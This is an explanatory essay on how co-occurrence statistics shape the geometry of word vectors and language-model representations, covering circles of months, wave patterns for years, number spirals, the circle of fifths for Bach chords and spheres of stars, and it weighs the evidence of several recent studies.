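The attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues covers only two-valued attributes, so the co-occurrence account needed a new derivation for the months. Karkada and colleagues assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. January then appears with February as often, relative to chance, as June does with July. A table of these co-occurrences for the twelve months is a circulant matrix, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place.

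The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Let C(d) be the table's entry for two months that are d months apart, and apply the table to a wave that repeats k times a year:

Σ C(d)·cos(2πk(x + d)/12) = [Σ C(d)·cos(2πkd/12)] · cos(2πkx/12).

Both sums run over all twelve values of d. The sine terms cancel because co-occurrence is the same d months earlier as d months later. This leaves the original wave multiplied by the number in square brackets, which is its eigenvalue. A sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so cosine and sine enter the word vectors together and with equal strength. Plotting one against the other gives a circle.

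In an example with the four seasons, the entry is 3 for a season paired with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones.

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| One wave (cosine) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| One wave (sine) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Two waves | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The constant pattern again cancels in all differences. The two middle patterns place winter at (1.22, 0), spring at (0, 1.22), summer at (−1.22, 0) and autumn at (0, −1.22). The last pattern raises winter and summer by 0.5 and lowers spring and autumn by 0.5, which bends the circle into a saddle.

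If opposite seasons appeared together as often as neighbouring ones, with an entry of 1 for both, the last three eigenvalues would all be 2, and the seasons would form a regular tetrahedron with no order. The seasons therefore form a circle only if those further apart in the year appear together less often, so that the slowest wave is the strongest.

Whether a circle forms also depends on the training objective. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words placed the months in a circle, matching the circular pattern of their correlations in the text. In small experiments with cyclic data, the circle disappeared as the number of dimensions grew and the autoencoder came close to perfect reconstruction. Word vectors, according to the theory, should still form a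 circle when they have enough dimensions to reproduce their target, because that target is the co-occurrence table itself. The exception is when the months' co-occurrences are deleted from the table.

### Two new predictions about years

Karkada and colleagues already knew about the circles, so the derivation is post hoc. They describe two further results, both about historical years, as new predictions.

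The first is the shape the years form when any two components are plotted against each other. Years form a line instead of a cycle, so the waves don't have to fit a whole number of times between the first year and the last. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the time between two years, each main component is still a sine or cosine wave, and faster waves are weaker. The plot should then show a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two oscillations of different frequencies trace.

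Karkada and colleagues estimated the rate of decline from Wikipedia's co-occurrence table, not from the word vectors. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks around the two world wars, which unusually many Wikipedia articles cover. Internal vectors from Gemma 2 2B had a similar overall shape, but those for years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, were more alike than the theory predicts because the model's tokenizer splits years into digits.

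The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but did not reliably predict their overall size. For simplicity, it assumes the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that the wave patterns survive under a weaker assumption.

This test was moderately risky because the exact frequencies could have been wrong, although Gurnee and colleagues had already reported curved, rippled arrangements for such sequences in 2025. As with the months, the match in Gemma does not show that co-occurrence is the cause, since similar waves would appear in any model where years become steadily less similar the further apart they are.

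The second prediction concerns how well a linear probe can recover the year from a limited number of components. Earlier work had shown that such probes succeed, so the new part is how quickly the error should fall. The probe has to build a straight line out of waves. In the cyclic case that the proof covers, with many evenly spaced points, the share of variance left unexplained by the first N waves is

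(6/π²) · [1/(N+1)² + 1/(N+2)² + …].

The predicted error is 39% with one wave, 11% with five and 6% with ten. Each wave uses two components, so doubling the number of components roughly halves the error. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on the word vectors for 60 of the years since 1900, and the training error fell at about the predicted rate. This tests the mathematics of the waves more than their cause, since vectors that had the same waves for another reason would give the same result. The experiment also used only word vectors, so it provides little evidence about language models.

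For places, the theory predicts that the main components vary slowly across a map. Karkada and colleagues found such patterns for 48 US states in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma. This test is weaker because they chose the parameters by eye and many theories would predict that neighbouring states are represented close together.

### Whether circles exist to add months

A rival explanation is that circles form because networks need them for modular addition, in which counting wraps around, so that four months after October is February. Small transformers trained only on modular addition do arrange numbers in circles and add by rotating around them. Engels and colleagues also show that larger models use the circle to identify the day or month in a question.

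But the circle does not depend on that computation. Word vectors form it even though their training includes no questions about adding months. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

A model that can add months may not use a circular representation of them to do so. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the internal vector from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Across all month questions, the copied part produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about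 months, made the model answer "February".

The model combines the two numbers at layer 18, using features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. In that layer, 28 neurons perform most of this computation, and switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. At the position where the model gives its answer, no circle of months appears until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

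This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, who moved the vector for the month named in the question. The model can use the circle to identify the starting month and do the addition elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may still add by rotating the circle. Either way, the circle does not require modular addition, though modular addition could strengthen it. Researchers could check this by training two matched models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without date arithmetic. If co-occurrence is the main cause of the circle, it should be almost equally clear in both models.

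Numbers are a harder case because language models do use the number spiral to add. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every model it examined, including GloVe. The same peaks appear in the raw frequencies of numbers in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The peaks therefore don't require a network that does arithmetic.

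A peak at period 10 also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens and tested this with a linear probe. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored about 0, although the LSTM had the larger peak. The LSTM's average vectors for the ten digits differed, but numbers with the same last digit were too scattered for a linear probe to separate the groups.

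When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared overall, the peaks remained but the probe's score fell to chance. A readable code therefore depends on which words and numbers appear together, as the co-occurrence account predicts. But the text alone does not determine the result, because the LSTM was trained on the same co-occurrences and learned a readable code only when the researchers added connections that let information skip layers.

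The simplest version of Karkada and colleagues' theory doesn't predict the number spiral either. If co-occurrence falls steadily with the distance between two numbers, slow waves dominate and no peak appears at period 10. The theory could predict a peak there if numbers ten apart appeared together unusually often, but someone would first have to check whether they do in the text. Training on arithmetic can also produce circular representations. When Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition, these formed reliably if the answer took several tokens, but with one-token answers their formation depended on the optimiser.

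### Chords, stars and other symmetries

The derivation for months relies on a symmetry in the co-occurrence table, which stays the same when every month is moved forward by the same amount. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the derivation to other operations that leave the table unchanged, such as rotations of a sphere. Each set of operations has its own family of wave-like functions. The theory predicts that the coordinates of the word vectors come from that family, and the text determines which functions are strongest.

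| Geometry | Seen before the theory derived it? |
|---|---|
| Circle of months | Yes, by Engels and colleagues in language models |
| Circle of fifths for musical chords | Yes, by Lahnala and colleagues in 2021 |
| Sphere of stars and constellations | Yes, by Berdnikov and Liokumovich in 2026 |
| Finer waves on the sphere of stars | No, Storan and colleagues predicted them and then found them |

Storan and colleagues checked the symmetry for the months directly in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average co-occurrence at each distance explained 87% of the variation between pairs of months.

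The chord result uses 371 chorales by Bach. The operations move every chord up by the same number of semitones or exchange major and minor chords. A table with exactly this symmetry explained 82% of the variation in how often chords appeared together. The strongest wave turns by 150 degrees for each semitone. Seven semitones therefore turn a chord by 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns, which puts it next to the original. Seven semitones is a fifth, so this arrangement is the circle of fifths. The average cosine between predicted and measured positions was 0.98. The theory explains why the chords form circles, but this particular circle dominates because of Bach's music.

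The stars provide the best test. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. Three coordinates are enough to represent a sphere. But if the similarity between two objects is a more complicated function of the angle between them than the cosine, the theory also predicts a group of five finer waves, then a group of seven, and so on. A model that stored only the three coordinates would have none of these finer waves.

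Storan and colleagues looked for the finer waves in the vectors that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had published. In Mistral Large 2, the predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.92 with the measured ones for the basic sphere and 0.73 for the first group of finer waves. When the objects were shuffled, the average cosines were 0.12 and 0.17. Five of the seven models had the waves in the predicted order. The researchers chose which components to search after seeing where the finer waves appeared, but they repeated the search on the shuffled objects, so the choice cannot explain most of the difference.

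The finer waves show that similarity in the model depends on angles in the sky, but not that the model learned this from co-occurrence. To connect it to co-occurrence, Storan and colleagues built word vectors from astronomy books. The average cosine was 0.55 for the basic sphere, against 0.22 after shuffling. However, they used only 4 of 24 books, chosen because the co-occurrence of stars in them correlated with the cosine of the angle between the stars. That pattern of co-occurrence produces the basic sphere, so the selection made a match much more likely.

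The selection did not check for the finer waves directly, so they are a fairer test, but the result was weak. Their average cosine was 0.39, while 5% of shuffled versions reached 0.35 or more. Storan and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text, 131,000 tokens, and their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much would be enough to match the language model on the basic sphere. Building word vectors from that much new text about observing the sky, without selecting it by co-occurrence, would show whether they are right.
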